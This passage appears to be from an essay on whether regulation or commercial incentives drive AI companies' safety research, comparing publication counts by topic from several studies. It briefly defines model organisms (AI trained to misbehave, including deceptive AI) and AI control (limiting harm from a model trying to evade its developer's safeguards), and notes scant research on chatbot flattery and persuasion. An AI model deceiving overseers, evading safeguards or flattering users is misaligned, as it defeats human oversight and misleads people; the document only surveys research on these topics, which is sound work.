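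*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) estimates that, across industry as a whole, the number of AI preprints written only by company researchers roughly doubled in 2024 and grew by another 20% in 2025. The few companies at the frontier could still be publishing less while many others publish more.

OpenAI's public writing follows regulatory events more closely than the paper counts do. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) examined 424 web articles and 180 publications from OpenAI. In the web articles, the words "safety" and "risk" became much more common after 2022 and peaked in 2024, the year of SB 1047 and the Seoul commitments. In the publications, their use spiked in 2019 and 2023. A company can change the emphasis of its website in a day, and it has more reason to write about safety when lawmakers are paying attention.

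### Which topics the companies choose

If regulation had been steering the companies' research, they should have favoured topics that help them comply with it. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. For each topic they asked whether a company would gain in reputation, find it easier to meet regulations, or get a more useful product. Some of their answers are summarised here:

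| Topic | Share of papers | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 39% | Fewer offensive answers | Fewer illegal answers | Much more helpful models |
| Interpretability | 24% | Helps with hiring | Could help explain AI decisions | Indirect, possibly large |
| Robustness | 13% | Fewer embarrassing failures | Needed in fields such as surgery | Allows riskier uses |
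| Safety evaluations | 11% | Supports claims of safety | Increasingly required | Some lessons for improving models |
| Model organisms | 1% | Could alarm the public | Could invite rules and lawsuits | Little |
| AI control | 0% | Matters mainly to experts | No known rules | Allows use of untrusted models |

Model organisms are AI systems that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehavior. AI control means limiting the harm a model can do even if it tries to evade its developer's safeguards.

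The companies published more than three times as many papers on the topic with the clearest commercial benefit as on safety evaluations, the topic with the clearest legal use. This suggests that commercial benefit influenced them more than regulation did, at least up to mid-2024, when few legal duties were in force. However, the companies could have run tests without publishing papers about them.

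Regulation can also discourage research. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney and colleagues suggested that companies might avoid research on model organisms because evidence of deceptive AI could lead to new laws, or help someone sue a company that had known about a danger. One reader objected in the discussion of the paper that this depends on what a company expects to find, because the case for regulation would be weaker if researchers struggled to produce a deceptive model. The objection is sound, but a company that is unsure of the result might still avoid the research.

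IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* relied on unreliable data. Its abstract is still the one from the first version, which included only 61 papers because of a coding error. After the correction, a researcher who knew Google DeepMind's interpretability work estimated that about half of it was still missing. Delaney and colleagues had searched company websites and preprint titles, so they missed papers that appeared in neither search. Anthropic also labels some of its short research updates as papers, which increases its count.

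Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do more work on AI control if outsiders showed that it was promising, and expected companies other than Anthropic to keep neglecting model organisms. Newer counts allow a rough check on these predictions. The three conferences had accepted only nine papers on control and five on model organisms by 2026. But those figures cover all authors, not just those at companies, and companies publish much of this work elsewhere. Anthropic's alignment blog, for example, includes work on model organisms.

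Only 55 of the 2,328 conference papers (2.4%) were about tests for dangerous abilities, which the EU's code requires. This is another sign that the law was not the main influence on academic research. It is weaker evidence about the companies, which publish many of their test results in system cards rather than conference papers.

Strauss and colleagues looked at a wider range of risks, including those that appear once a product is in use. They identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 generative AI papers that five companies and six universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies concentrated on aligning and testing models, mostly before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion or false answers.

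The 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI. Safety and reliability papers of every kind made up only about 16%, so the gap is smaller than it first appears. The estimate relies on keywords in titles and abstracts, and the data exclude papers that Meta published only on its own website. Still, the companies published only six papers on behaviour such as flattery and persuasion, and none on addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots.

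Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. Their study ended four months before the EU published its code, so regulation had not yet given companies much reason to change. Silva's later data suggest the gap continued through 2025, at least in conference papers. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned direct harms to society, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and 94% relied on automated measurement.

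The number of company papers on harmful manipulation would be a better test of European influence than the total number of safety papers. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework before the EU code required signatories to assess manipulation risk, so an increase in these papers from 2026 onwards would be hard to explain without the law. The lack of an increase would be weaker evidence, because companies can send this work to the AI Office without publishing it.
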